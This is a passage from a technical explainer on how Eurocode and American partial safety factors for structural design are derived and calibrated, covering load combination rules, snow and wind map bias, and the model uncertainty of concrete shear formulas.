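|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural steel | 0.05 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Reinforcing bars | 0.045 | 0.93 | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| Glued-laminated timber | 0.15 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| Concrete | 0.10 | 0.84 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| Solid timber | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.3 | 0.54 |
| Masonry | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.5 | 0.51 |

Structural steel has a safety margin even though its partial factor is 1.0. Its characteristic strength is a nominal value that only about 1 specimen in 10,000 falls below, whereas for most of the other materials it is the 5% fractile. The design strengths of structural steel and reinforcing bars are therefore about equally far below their respective averages.

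The factors in the Eurocodes are recommendations. Governments remain responsible for safety, so each country can set its own values for many of the numbers in a National Annex. The Joint Research Centre calculated β for members designed with these national values under a typical proportion of variable load. The results ranged from 2.9 for a Latvian composite slab of steel and concrete to 6.8 for a British masonry wall. Some of that spread comes from the difference between the types of member. The Centre judged the overall level of reliability to be good.

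### Fixed sensitivity factors

For ordinary buildings, EN 1990 sets a target β of 3.8 over 50 years, a notional failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The corresponding one-year target is 4.7, or about 1 in 770,000. The two are equivalent only if the main uncertainty comes from loads whose yearly maxima are independent. A weak beam stays weak from one year to the next, so the risk from uncertain strength does not add up over the years in the same way. EN 1990 sets other targets for structures whose failure would do more or less harm.

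The American target β for dead and live load was only 3.0, but European beams are not necessarily stronger. For a steel beam with equal permanent and live loads, the Eurocode factors require a characteristic strength of 2.85 times the permanent load, while the 1980 American factors with a φ of 0.85 require 3.29 times. Neither the targets nor these strengths can be compared directly, because the two codes define their loads differently and the two calculations of β used different statistics.

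EN 1990 gets around Köhler's objection to setting loads and strengths separately by fixing the sensitivity factors at 0.8 for resistance and 0.7 for load effect for every structure. With a β of 3.8, the design resistance is set so that the real resistance has a probability of Φ(−0.8 × 3.8), or about 1 in 850, of falling below it. The design load effect is set so that the real load effect has a probability of Φ(−0.7 × 3.8), or about 1 in 260, of exceeding it.

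The squares of 0.8 and 0.7 add up to 1.13, while the squares of true sensitivity factors add up to 1. The excess provides a small reserve to allow for not knowing the right values. In the running example from the first section, the load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and the strength has a coefficient of variation of 10%. The exact calculation gave a required average strength of 229 for a β of 3.8. With the fixed factors, the design load is 100 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 25, or 166.5, and the design strength is 1 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 0.10, or 0.696, of the average, so the average strength has to be 239. The beam is about 4% stronger than necessary and its β is 4.0.

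The shortcut is less accurate when one side has most of the scatter. If both variables are normal, the achieved β is

3.8 × (0.8 + 0.7r) / √(1 + r²)

where r is the standard deviation of the load effect divided by that of the resistance. The result peaks at 4.04 when r is about 0.9. It falls to 3.5 when r is 3 and to 3.0 when r is 7.6. EN 1990 allows the fixed values only for r between 0.16 and 7.6. Outside that range, it assigns 1.0 to the variable with the larger standard deviation and 0.4 to the other.

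Accepting this inaccuracy lets committees work independently. The concrete committee can set its factor from how much concrete varies, without knowing whether the beam will carry snow or furniture. A country can revise its snow factor without changing the rules for steel, timber and masonry.

The shortcut does not explain the origin of most of the recommended factors, however. According to a note in the BSI edition, they were set mainly by calibration to long experience of building tradition. Probabilistic methods played a larger part in later development. The two factors for reinforced concrete are a useful test because the theory reproduces both.

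### Deriving 1.5 for concrete and 1.15 for reinforcement

If strength is lognormal and its characteristic value is the 5% fractile, the partial factor is approximately

γ = exp(0.8 × 3.8 × VR − 1.645 × Vm)

VR is the coefficient of variation of the resistance, and Vm is that of the material alone. The first term is the distance from the average down to the design value, and the second is the part of that distance the characteristic value already covers. The usual derivation combines three sources of scatter by adding their squares.

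| | Concrete | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| V of the strength formula | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| V of the geometry | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| V of the material | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Combined VR | 0.166 | 0.069 |
| 0.8 × 3.8 × VR | 0.504 | 0.209 |
| 1.645 × Vm | 0.247 | 0.066 |
| Partial factor | 1.29 | 1.15 |

The reinforcement factor is now complete, but the concrete factor needs another allowance because concrete in a structure is usually weaker than the carefully made cylinders or cubes that laboratories test. Multiplying 1.29 by 1.15 for this difference gives 1.49, which the code rounds to 1.5.

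Measurements support most of these inputs. *Calibration of Partial Safety Factors for precast concrete products* (de Chefdebien and Bernardi, 2004) draws on a measurement campaign in 21 European factories. It gives 15% as the usual coefficient of variation for concrete strength and 0.85 as the usual ratio of strength in the structure to strength in specimens, and it uses 5% for the error of the strength formula. Cores drilled from factory-made members gave a ratio of 0.86, and dividing 1.29 by 0.86 gives 1.50.

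The effective depth of a beam or slab is the distance from its compressed face to its reinforcing bars. A Eurocode 2 background document puts the standard deviation of this depth at 8.6 mm in members up to 150 mm deep and 12.9 mm in members 400 mm deep, or about 6% and 3% of the member's depth. The 5% assumed for geometry is therefore realistic for thin slabs and cautious for deep beams. For the bars, Köhler and colleagues use 4.5%, close to the 4% in the derivation. The 0.025 in the reinforcement formula has the least support, but leaving it out would lower the factor only from 1.15 to 1.14.

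The agreement with 1.5 is not strong evidence for the inputs, though, because quite different inputs would give similar factors. A coefficient of variation of 10% for the concrete would give 1.42, and 20% would give 1.58.

### How quality control lowers a factor

Factories control their concrete more closely than building sites do. De Chefdebien and Bernardi found that a realistic coefficient of variation for factory concrete is 6%, compared with the usual 15%. Using 6% in the derivation lowers the partial factor for concrete from 1.49 to 1.38. Their own calibration, which covered beams, columns and slabs in bending and shear, supported a smaller cut of 5%, from 1.5 to about 1.43.

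Either reduction looks modest for such a large drop in scatter because most of the benefit comes through the characteristic strength. When concrete is more uniform, its 5% fractile rises towards its average, by 16% in this example. Together with the lower partial factor, this raises the design strength by 25% for the same average strength.

De Chefdebien and Bernardi found no general case for lowering the reinforcement factor. The derivation suggests that this is because geometry accounts for more than half of the variance and steel strength for only about a third. A bar placed 10 mm too high makes little difference in a deep beam but can noticeably weaken a thin slab. They therefore supported a factor 5% lower for precast members that are sensitive to geometry, such as slabs less than 250 mm deep, and 7% lower with tighter tolerances.

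In *Quality Control and Structural Reliability*, Bakeer and Jäger (2025) calculate how inspection would affect a wall of concrete blocks. Controlling both the blocks and the workmanship lowers the masonry factor from 1.5 to about 1.38 and saves about 8% of the material. Better control of the mortar hardly helps, because a 10% change in mortar strength changes masonry strength by less than 2%, whereas the same change in block strength changes it by almost 6%.

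EN 1990 permits a lower material factor where inspection is stricter than required, on the basis that the better control offsets the reduction and keeps reliability the same. According to the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Reduced reinforcement through reduced material partial factors*, designers who use this option in Eurocode 2 need less reinforcing steel, which lowers the building's carbon emissions.

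### Whether the recommended factors reach the target

Most of the factors came from tradition, so researchers have had to check afterwards whether they give a β of 3.8. Like the American group in 1979, they calculate β for members that only just satisfy the code. They mainly vary the share of variable load in the total load, then average the results, weighting each design by how common it is.

In *Calibrating Partial Factors*, Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora (2019) studied steel members under Central European conditions, with snow, wind or live load making up 10 to 90% of the total load. The average β over 50 years was 3.6, or 3.3 under an alternative load combination rule that reduces the permanent load.

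Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen covered 810 design cases, including concrete, steel, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations. The average reliability index was 3.74, close to the target, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to notional failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 290,000. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2023), in *Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes*, weighted six kinds of member by European construction output and found an average of 3.82.

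| Study | Members | Share of variable load | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadolski and colleagues | Steel | 0.1 to 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Köhler and colleagues | Nine combinations of material and failure | 0.1 to 0.8 | 3.74 |
| Formichi and colleagues | Six combinations of material and failure | 0.2 to 0.83 | 3.82 |

A fourth study, *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes*, found that average reliability was generally above the target, but the scatter was large and a significant share of designs fell short.

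The differences between these averages are smaller than the uncertainty in each. When Nadolski and colleagues entered ranges instead of single values for their statistics, β for a typical design became an interval about 1.1 wide. They also calculated an average of only 2.3 for steel members designed to Belarusian standards, and engineers there regard such members as safe enough because failures are rare. Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence that the Eurocodes have led to more failures. An average of 3.6 or 3.74 is therefore weak evidence that European structures are unsafe. The wide scatter between designs is a more reliable finding, because an error in the statistics that affects all designs alike would leave most of the scatter unchanged.

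### Too much cover for weight, too little for snow and wind

Within this scatter, designs dominated by permanent load tend to exceed the target, while those dominated by snow or wind tend to fall short of it. The table shows why by applying the design-value formulas to the load statistics of Köhler and colleagues, with the fixed sensitivity factor of 0.7 and a β of 3.8. For variable loads, the average is for the 50-year maximum, and V includes errors in the load model. The fifth column gives the factors that Köhler and colleagues obtained by calibrating all the loads together.

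| Load | Average ÷ characteristic | V | Factor from the formula | Calibrated factor | Recommended factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of concrete | 1.02 | 0.05 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| Live | 0.74 | 0.28 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.5 |
| Wind | 0.89 | 0.30 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 1.5 |
| Snow | 0.99 | 0.33 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 1.5 |

Engineers can predict the weight of a concrete floor to within a few per cent, so a factor of 1.35 is larger than necessary. Snow, wind and live load have similar scatter, but a single factor of 1.5 cannot suit them all because their characteristic values are not equally cautious. The characteristic live load is well above its average 50-year maximum, which leaves less for the partial factor to cover, whereas the characteristic snow load is about equal to its average 50-year maximum, so the factor has to provide nearly all of the margin.

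The fixed sensitivity factors add to the problem. In a light roof under heavy snow, the load varies far more than the strength of the steel, so the load's true sensitivity factor is well above the fixed value of 0.7.

Köhler and colleagues cut the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24 by using separate factors for each load. Nadolski and colleagues found similar factors for steel: about 2.4 for snow, 2.1 for wind, 1.6 for live load and 1.05 for permanent load, with a steel factor of 1.25. In their calculation, sets with a snow factor anywhere from 1.6 to 2.8 performed equally well, because a higher material factor with lower load factors gives the same beam.

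Meinen and Steenbergen, in *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, recommend more modest changes after checking many members in several materials. They would lower the factor on self-weight for materials whose weight varies little, and raise the wind and snow factors slightly. They would also calculate reliability for one year instead of 50. These changes would not require revising the Eurocodes for individual materials, the benefit that the fixed sensitivity factors were meant to provide.

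### Hidden caution in load maps

A snow factor of 2.35 would make many roofs much heavier, and it may be unnecessary. These calculations usually assume that the characteristic load on a national map is the true 98% fractile of the yearly maximum. Formichi and colleagues compared the maps of several countries with weather records and found that the mapped loads tend to be too high. In Germany, the snow load calculated from records averages 0.71 times the mapped value, and the wind pressure 0.83 times. Applying a factor of 1.5 to the German mapped values is therefore like applying about 2.1 to the snow load calculated from records and 1.8 to the wind pressure.

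The factors were recalibrated with and without this bias. One version with the bias treats it as the same everywhere, and the other lets it vary from place to place.

| Load | Recommended | Bias ignored | Bias varies | Bias constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.52 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 2.14 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| Live | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

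The hidden caution removes more than half of the apparent shortfall for snow but much less for wind, whose bias is smaller and less consistent. If the permanent factor stays at 1.35, the best single factor for all variable loads is 1.57 with the bias ignored and 1.52 with a varying bias, so the recommended 1.5 is close to the best choice.

In *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (2025), the same three researchers conclude that the Eurocodes meet their targets once the bias is included. They argue that ignoring it would increase the factors without justification and waste material. Their 2023 figures support this for the average, which rises from 3.82 to 3.90 when a varying bias is included. Structural steel rises from 3.68 to 3.77, almost reaching the target. Timber rises from 3.48 to 3.57 but still misses it, while masonry was already above it at 4.23.

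The surplus safety margin on permanent load makes up for the shortfall on snow on average across the building stock, but not in a light steel roof, which has little permanent load. Such a roof depends on the local map overstating the load, and that overstatement varies from place to place by about 17% for snow and 27% for wind. The earlier American snow maps similarly gave an adequate margin on average but too little in places like Baltimore.

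The same caution could also be counted twice. Formichi and colleagues describe the high mapped values as an indirect way to cover uncertainty about the climate loads. A calibration that treats the bias as a reserve has to include that uncertainty somewhere else, or it will use up an allowance that the mapmakers included for good reason.

Other hidden reserves are harder to measure. Nadolski and colleagues cite a comparison in which the Eurocode's total wind force often exceeded wind tunnel results by more than 40%. They also point out that most live load surveys are over 30 years old. If the load models based on these surveys are too severe, the calculated β of ordinary floors is too low.

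### The second generation

European committees have now revised all the Eurocodes. The new EN 1990 keeps the target β of 3.8 over 50 years and offers countries three rules for combining loads. Köhler and colleagues assessed it with the existing load factors of 1.35 and 1.5. The rule with the highest average β, 3.74, also has the largest scatter, while the other two average about 3.5. An annex now gives guidance on calibration. The Joint Research Centre's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024) supplies a common set of probabilistic models, so that future studies need not disagree because of different starting statistics. A separate part, EN 1990-2, covers existing structures, according to the programme for the Joint Research Centre's October 2026 webinar, *Second generation of Eurocode EN 1990 ‘Basis of structural design’*.

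The fib Model Code 2020, a model for future concrete codes by the International Federation for Structural Concrete, already has separate factors for snow, wind and live load. *Investigating calibration potential of load partial factors in fib Model Code 2020* (2025) found that separating them makes reliability more even and that the factors for permanent loads could still be improved.

The concrete code changed more on the resistance side. Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete*, report that EN 1992-1-1:2023 keeps 1.5 for concrete and 1.15 for reinforcement. It adds a factor of 1.4 for shear in members without shear reinforcement, including punching, in which a column breaks through a slab. Annex A of the code gives a formula for adjusting all three:

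γM = exp(0.8 × 3.8 × VR) / μR

Here μR is the average resistance divided by the resistance that the design formula gives with characteristic and nominal values. The calculation is the same as the one used to derive 1.5 and 1.15, except that μR now includes the conservatism of the characteristic value and the difference between specimens and structures. For shear, the annex gives a VR of 0.137 and a μR of 1.085, and the formula yields a factor of 1.40. Errors in the strength formula account for about 60% of the variance. Better control of the concrete would reduce this factor only slightly, because shear resistance varies with the cube root of concrete strength.

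The old Annex A already allowed lower factors for stricter quality control and for measured dimensions. The new one extends this to more situations, including existing structures, and publishes the statistics behind the factors, so an engineer can replace an assumed value with a measured one. For example, it takes the coefficient of variation of the effective depth as 5% at a depth of 200 mm, and its formula gives 2% at 800 mm. *The Second Generation Eurocodes* (Pérez Caldentey, 2025), a set of slides for a June 2025 workshop, lists this "rational method to modify material partial factors" among the key changes to the concrete code. The revision also aimed to leave fewer values to national choice.

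CEN, the European standards organisation, set a deadline of 30 March 2026 for sending the final texts of the second-generation Eurocodes to national standards bodies. Countries have until 30 September 2027 to publish them and must withdraw conflicting first-generation standards by 30 March 2028. The National Standards Authority of Ireland plans to adopt the complete set by the end of March 2027 (NSAI, 2026). Standard Norway's *Next generation Eurocodes (second-generation)* gives the start of 2028 as the publication date in Norway. In the United Kingdom, BSI advises designers to treat the first generation as the applicable standard until the withdrawal date, unless the relevant authority specifies otherwise.

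## Wind, snow and occupancy loads acting together

Calibration studies mostly pair a structure's own weight with a single variable load, but the columns of an ordinary building carry people, snow and wind. Adding the largest value each load will reach in 50 years overstates the demand, because the worst storm will probably strike when the building holds an ordinary number of people. Codes therefore allow a reduction, but they have differed over its size and which loads it should apply to.

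### How loads vary in time

The National Bureau of Standards report sorts loads by how they change over time. Permanent loads, such as the weight of the structure, stay nearly constant. Sustained loads, such as office furniture and staff, stay about the same for years and then change suddenly when a new tenant moves in. Transient loads, such as extreme winds and earthquakes, are so brief that engineers can treat them as spikes.

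Each variable load therefore needs two distributions, one for its largest value in 50 years and one for its everyday value, meaning the load at a random moment. Engineers call the everyday value the arbitrary-point-in-time value. In the statistics behind the 1980 American factors, the everyday live load averages 24% of the nominal value for a member affected by 400 square feet of floor, and 48% for one affected by 3,600 square feet. The everyday wind load averages only about 1% of its nominal value.

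### The Ferry Borges and Castanheta model

In 1971 J. Ferry Borges and M. Castanheta published a model that replaces the irregular history of each load with a sequence of rectangular blocks. The load keeps one value throughout a block and then takes a new value, independent of the last. The number of blocks in the period is the repetition number, r. If F(x) is the probability that the load stays below x in one block, the probability that it stays below x in all of them is F(x) to the power r.

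*Analysis of partial safety factor method based on reliability analysis* (Salehi, 2019) sets out the calculation for a slowly changing load with r₁ blocks and a faster one with r₂.

1. Choose the blocks so that each block of the slow load contains a whole number of blocks of the fast one, r₂/r₁.
2. Raise the fast load's distribution to the power r₂/r₁. This gives its largest value during one block of the slow load.
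3. Add the slow load's value in that block, which gives the distribution of the largest total in the block.
4. Raise that distribution to the power r₁ to get the largest total in the whole period.

Suppose that an office changes tenants every five years, that each tenant has a 10% chance of loading the floor heavily, and that each year has a 4% chance of a severe storm. Over 50 years, the building has a 65% chance of at least one heavy tenant and an 87% chance of at least one severe storm. But in any one tenancy the chance of a severe storm is 18%, so the chance of both a heavily loaded floor and a severe storm is 1.8%. Over ten tenancies, the chance that both occur in the same tenancy at least once is 17%.

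Treating a brief peak as if it lasted a whole block is conservative, though the National Bureau of Standards group thought the effect was small for short blocks. It was more concerned that load surveys seldom show how long the blocks should be or how often a load is absent. The results were quite sensitive to both, so the group used a simpler rule for its calibration.

### Turkstra's rule

Carl Turkstra proposed the rule in 1972. It states that the total load peaks when one load is at its lifetime maximum and the others are at their everyday values. For dead, live and wind load, the code writer considers two cases:

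- dead load + 50-year maximum live load + everyday wind
- dead load + everyday live load + 50-year maximum wind

The code writer calculates β for each case and takes the lower value. Each additional variable load adds only one case, and nobody has to estimate repetition numbers.

The rule is unsafe when maxima, or values close to them, have a substantial chance of coinciding. In the office example, the worst storm in 50 years has an 87% chance of being severe, and the floor has a 10% chance of being heavily loaded during that storm. The rule puts the chance of both at 8.7%, about half the correct figure. The other case, the heaviest tenant with the wind of a random year, gives only 2.6%. The rule underestimates the chance because it counts only the worst storm, whereas a building that goes through several severe storms has several chances of having a heavily loaded floor during one of them.

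This error shrinks as the extreme loads become rarer. If a severe storm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year, the chance of both is 0.50% under the block model and 0.49% under Turkstra's rule. Well-designed structures fail only under rare loads, so this comparison is more relevant to a code.

Turkstra's rule can also fail when one load causes another. Chou, Mensing and colleagues (1980), in *Seismic Safety Margins Research Program Load Combination Project*, studied this problem for nuclear power plants, where an earthquake may break a pipe and the escaping fluid may load the structure. For unrelated loads, they multiply the frequency of the first by its duration and by the frequency of the second. For example, with one six-hour windstorm a year and one strong earthquake every 500 years, an earthquake would strike during a windstorm about once in 730,000 years. But if each earthquake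 had a 1% chance of breaking a pipe, the earthquake and pipe-break loads would occur together about once in 50,000 years. The everyday value of a pipe-break load is zero, so the rule would leave it out of the earthquake case.

Most of the evidence for the rule comes from more exact calculations. Larrabee (1981) developed a method with Cornell for calculating how often the combined load rises past a given level. Either load can push the total past that level while the other is at its everyday value, so the rate is the sum of two terms that resemble Turkstra's two cases. According to the National Bureau of Standards report, such studies found the rule to be a good approximation in many practical cases. The report adds that structures often fail when a single load reaches an extreme value, which is the assumption behind the rule.

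The evidence on Turkstra's rule is less favourable for loads that make a structure vibrate. *A Method for the Combination of Stochastic Time Varying Load Effects*, a University of Illinois thesis, found that the rule did not give consistent results at all levels of probability when several dynamic loads act together.

### Reducing the whole sum or only the companion loads

Suppose that a column carries a dead load of 100, a live load of 60 and a wind load of 40, all as nominal values in the same units. Applying the full 1980 American load factors to all three gives

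1.2 × 100 + 1.6 × 60 + 1.3 × 40 = 268

The traditional way to reduce such a total was to allow stresses one-third higher when wind acted, which is equivalent to multiplying the total load by three-quarters. The unfactored total of 200 becomes 150, less than the 160 from dead and live load alone, so the wind does not affect the design. But this method also reduces the dead load, which is always present. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) warns that engineers who use the one-third increase with modern load combinations usually take the same reduction twice.

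The Canadian code of the 1970s left the dead load alone and reduced the sum of the variable loads. It multiplied the sum by 1.0 for one variable load, 0.7 for two and 0.6 for three. With the load factors that Chou and colleagues quote, the column needs

1.25 × 100 + 0.7 × (1.5 × 60 + 1.5 × 40) = 230

This exceeds the 215 that dead and live load require without wind, so it governs the design.

The weakness of the Canadian method is that it reduces all variable loads by the same factor, even when they act on a member in different ways. The National Bureau of Standards report considers a column inside a symmetrical frame, where the building's weight and occupants compress the column while wind bends it. Multiplying both variable loads by 0.7 leaves the column designed for only 70% of the bending from the maximum wind, even though that wind may well occur while the building is occupied. Turkstra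 (1980) compared the formats numerically and also preferred to reduce only the companion loads.

The Eurocodes apply the full factor to the leading variable load and multiply each companion load by a further factor, ψ₀. The recommended ψ₀ is 0.7 for live load in homes, offices and shops, 1.0 for storage areas, and 0.6 for wind. For snow it is 0.7 in the Nordic countries and at high altitudes and 0.5 elsewhere. With live load leading, the column needs

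1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 60 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 40 = 261

With wind leading, it needs 258.

The American combinations follow Turkstra's rule most directly. The 1980 group gave each companion load its own factor, based on its everyday value:

- live load leading: 1.2 × 100 + 1.6 × 60 = 216
- wind leading: 1.2 × 100 + 1.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 202

The column must therefore carry 216. The first combination omits wind because the everyday wind load is close to zero. The second would govern if the wind load exceeded about 51.

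| Code | Full factors on all loads | Governing combination | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 1980 | 268 | 216 | 19% |
| Canadian, 1970s | 275 | 230 | 16% |
| Eurocode, basic rule | 285 | 261 | 8% |

The totals are not comparable between codes, but the last column shows how much credit each code gives for peaks that do not coincide.

The American list is also shorter because it states the important combinations explicitly. For dead, live, wind and snow load, it has four combinations, while the National Bureau of Standards group counted up to 14 possible combinations in the Canadian format and 32 in the European one.

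### Deriving a European companion factor

The European reduction is small partly because the recommended ψ₀ values are cautious. Salehi derives ψ₀ from the Ferry Borges and Castanheta model. Suppose wind is the companion to a live load that changes every five years, so r₁ is 10, and the 50-year maximum wind load follows a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for extremes, with a coefficient of variation of 0.35.

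1. As a leading load, wind has the usual 1 in 260 chance of exceeding its design value in 50 years. That design value is 2.36 times the average 50-year maximum.
2. Spread over ten blocks, the same risk is about 1 in 2,600 per block, which corresponds to a β of 3.36.
3. A companion load contributes less to the total uncertainty, so the method multiplies this β by 0.4. The result, 1.34, allows a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the companion design value in a block. That value is 0.86 times the average 50-year maximum.
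4. The companion factor is 0.86/2.36, or 0.37.

The recommended value for wind is 0.6, while Denmark uses 0.3 for both wind and snow. Salehi concludes that the recommended factors are generally conservative and attributes this to a rough calibration against older methods such as allowable stress design.

Salehi also proposed simply adding each companion load at its characteristic value, since 1.5ψ₀ is usually close to 1. The column would then need 265 instead of 261. A draft of the second-generation EN 1990 included this as an option wherever 1.5ψ₀ is about 1.

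### The three European combination rules

EN 1990 also lets countries choose how to combine the permanent load with the variable loads. They can use the basic rule, Expression 6.10, or one of two alternatives. In the first alternative, the designer checks Expressions 6.10a and 6.10b and uses the more demanding one. Expression 6.10a treats the permanent load as the leading load and every variable load as a companion. Expression 6.10b treats a variable load as the leading load and applies a reduction factor of 0.85 to the permanent load. The second alternative is the same, except that 6.10a leaves out the variable loads.

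The table gives the rules for a permanent load G and one variable load Q. The 50-year values of β come from Köhler and colleagues. The last column comes from *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990* (2022), in which Croce, Formichi and Landi examined the annexes of 24 countries.

| Rule | Required design resistance | Average β | Standard deviation of β | Countries |
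|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.10 | 1.35G + 1.5Q | 3.74 | 0.46 | 13 |
| 6.10a with 6.10b | larger of 1.35G + 1.5ψ₀Q and 1.15G + 1.5Q | 3.51 | 0.39 | 5 |
| Modified 6.10a with 6.10b | larger of 1.35G and 1.15G + 1.5Q | 3.48 | 0.37 | 1 |

The other five countries let the designer choose between the first two rules. Germany does not permit 6.10a and 6.10b.

Using different statistics, Salehi calculated higher average reliability indices of 4.29 for 6.10 and 4.10 for 6.10a with 6.10b. In both studies, the average is about 0.2 lower for 6.10a with 6.10b than for 6.10.

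Both alternatives save material by reducing the surplus safety of heavy structures. If permanent load makes up 80% of the total characteristic load and ψ₀ is 0.7, 6.10a with 6.10b requires 6.5% less strength than 6.10, and the modified version requires 12% less. Salehi favours 6.10a with 6.10b because it is more economical and gives more even reliability.

Croce and colleagues defend 6.10 by arguing that a structure dominated by its own weight stays near its minimum reliability throughout its life, while one dominated by variable load does so only during occasional peaks. This argument does little to counter the β values in the table, which already cover the whole 50 years. Their objection to the modified rule is stronger. They found that the rule lowers reliability most where permanent load dominates, and they consider the economic case for it very weak.

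### The argument for adding loads in full

All these methods treat the loads as independent, so a roof that is heavier than planned is no more likely than any other to receive heavy snow. Poutanen (2018), in *Combination of permanent and variable loads*, accepts that the loads arise independently but argues that designers should still add them without reduction. If the permanent and variable loads are both 1, adding them gives 2, whereas the independent calculation gives about 1.8.

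*Combination of permanent and variable load is dependent*, a 2021 paper by Poutanen and two colleagues, gives reasons for this view. A single snowfall loads many structures at once, including those with unusually high permanent loads. Designers also use one calculation for many similar beams, so it has to cover the worst combination among them. In *Excessive load* (2023), the same researchers add that every structure is carrying its permanent load when the largest variable load of its life occurs. They estimate that adding the loads in full raises the safety factors by about 10%.

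Shared snowfall does not raise an individual roof's probability of failure. When heavy snow falls on a thousand roofs, several may fail in the same winter, but the snow on one roof adds no load to the others, so the independent calculation still gives each roof's chance of failure. Someone responsible for all thousand roofs might reasonably want each to be safer, which would be a reason to raise the target reliability.

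Köhler and colleagues know of no rise in failures under any of the three rules, but this is weak evidence for current practice. The average β values correspond to 50-year failure probabilities of about 1 in 11,000 for 6.10 and 1 in 4,000 for the modified rule, and failure records are unlikely to reveal such a small difference.

Researchers disagree less in practice than in theory. *Excessive load* acknowledges that researchers apparently regard the independent method as the most correct, and reports that the two methods give loads within 1% of each other when both use the 50-year maximum of the variable load, the value that Turkstra's rule pairs with the permanent load. Poutanen and colleagues mainly object to basing calculations on the variable load of a shorter period, such as five years, and to the further reductions in 6.10a and 6.10b. They class 6.10 as a dependent combination because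 it applies both loads in full. More than half of the countries that Croce and colleagues examined already use 6.10.

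## Predicting the shear strength of concrete members

Strength formulas are approximations, so even an engineer who knew the exact loads on a beam, its dimensions and the strength of its concrete and steel could not predict exactly when it would fail. The partial factors have to cover this error too. It is usually a few per cent for concrete beams in bending but much larger in shear. For one very thick slab, an American code formula overestimated the shear failure load almost fourfold.

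### Why shear is harder to predict than bending

A load that bends a beam compresses the top and stretches the bottom. Concrete cracks easily when stretched, so steel bars near the bottom carry the tension. In most beams these bars yield before the concrete crushes. The bending strength therefore depends mainly on the amount of steel, its strength and its distance from the compressed concrete, all of which engineers know fairly well.

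Shear is the tendency of one part of a beam to slide past the next. It opens diagonal cracks between the load and the support. Vertical steel links called stirrups can hold these cracks together, but builders often leave them out of thick slabs to save time. The concrete must then carry the force across the crack, largely through stones on one face that lock against the other. This interlock weakens as the crack widens.

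In 1980, the National Bureau of Standards group found no completely satisfactory mechanical model of shear failure. *Shear behaviour of thick slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) reports that the major codes give almost identical bending strengths, but their shear strengths for the same thick slab can differ by a factor of up to three.

### The Toronto slab test

In 2015 the University of Toronto tested a concrete beam that represented a 250 mm wide strip of a slab 4 metres thick. The beam spanned 19 metres and weighed 48 tonnes. A hydraulic jack pressed down on it 12 metres from one support and 7 metres from the other. Only the shorter side had stirrups, so the researchers expected the longer side to fail first.

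Before the test, academics and practising engineers entered a competition to predict the result. The longer side failed at a jack load of 685 kilonewtons, about the weight of 70 tonnes. Half of the 66 entries had predicted between 1.5 and 5.5 times that load.

The codes' predictions differed just as widely. The Canadian code predicted 675 kN and the 2014 American code 2,615 kN. The American formula left out the size effect, which makes thick members fail at lower shear stresses than thin ones. If one slab is twice as thick as another and their steel bars have the same strain, its cracks will be about twice as wide at mid-depth, so the stones in the concrete interlock less well. A companion beam 300 mm deep, made from the same concrete, withstood 2.8 times the shear stress of the 4-metre strip.

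The 2019 American code does include a size effect and predicts 394 kN for the strip, which is safe but very conservative. Stirrups largely suppress the size effect. After the researchers repaired the failed side, the side with stirrups carried 2,161 kN, although its shorter length also helped.

### Measuring the error of a formula

Engineers describe a formula's error by the ratio

θ = measured strength / predicted strength

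The mean of θ over many tests is the formula's bias. If it is above 1, the formula underestimates strength on average. The coefficient of variation of θ, written Vθ, measures the scatter. The bias and Vθ together describe the model uncertainty, which engineers treat as random even though a formula's error for a particular beam is fixed.

The estimate comes from a database of laboratory tests:

1. Select members that failed in the way the formula describes.
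2. Predict the strength of each from its measured dimensions and material strengths, leaving out all safety factors.
3. Divide each measured strength by the prediction, and calculate the mean and coefficient of variation of the ratios.
4. Check whether the ratios change with depth, concrete strength or the amount of steel. A trend means that the formula treats that variable wrongly.
5. Remove the scatter that comes from the tests themselves.

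For bending, the National Bureau of Standards group found a mean of 1.01 and a Vθ of 0.046, which is close to the 0.05 assumed for the strength formula in deriving the partial factor of 1.5 for concrete. For shear, the group compared a published equation with tests of 62 beams with stirrups and 96 without. The mean was 1.09 and Vθ was 0.115, so the scatter was two and a half times that for bending.

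### The model partial factor

If θ is lognormal with mean μθ, its design value is approximately μθ exp(−αθβVθ). The model partial factor, by which the designer divides the predicted strength, is the reciprocal:

γθ = exp(αθβVθ) / μθ

The sensitivity factor αθ depends on how much of the uncertainty in resistance comes from the formula. The Eurocodes set the sensitivity factor for total resistance at 0.8, so the formula's share is 0.8 Vθ/VR, where VR includes all sources of scatter in resistance. The table shows the results for a β of 3.8. The bending column uses the National Bureau of Standards values for a typical reinforced concrete beam, and the shear column uses the values in EN 1992-1-1:2023, the new European concrete code, for members without stirrups.

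| | Bending | Shear |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of θ | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Vθ | 0.046 | 0.107 |
| VR | 0.11 | 0.137 |
| Formula's share of the variance | 17% | 61% |
| αθ | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| exp(αθβVθ) | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| Model partial factor | 1.05 | 1.17 |

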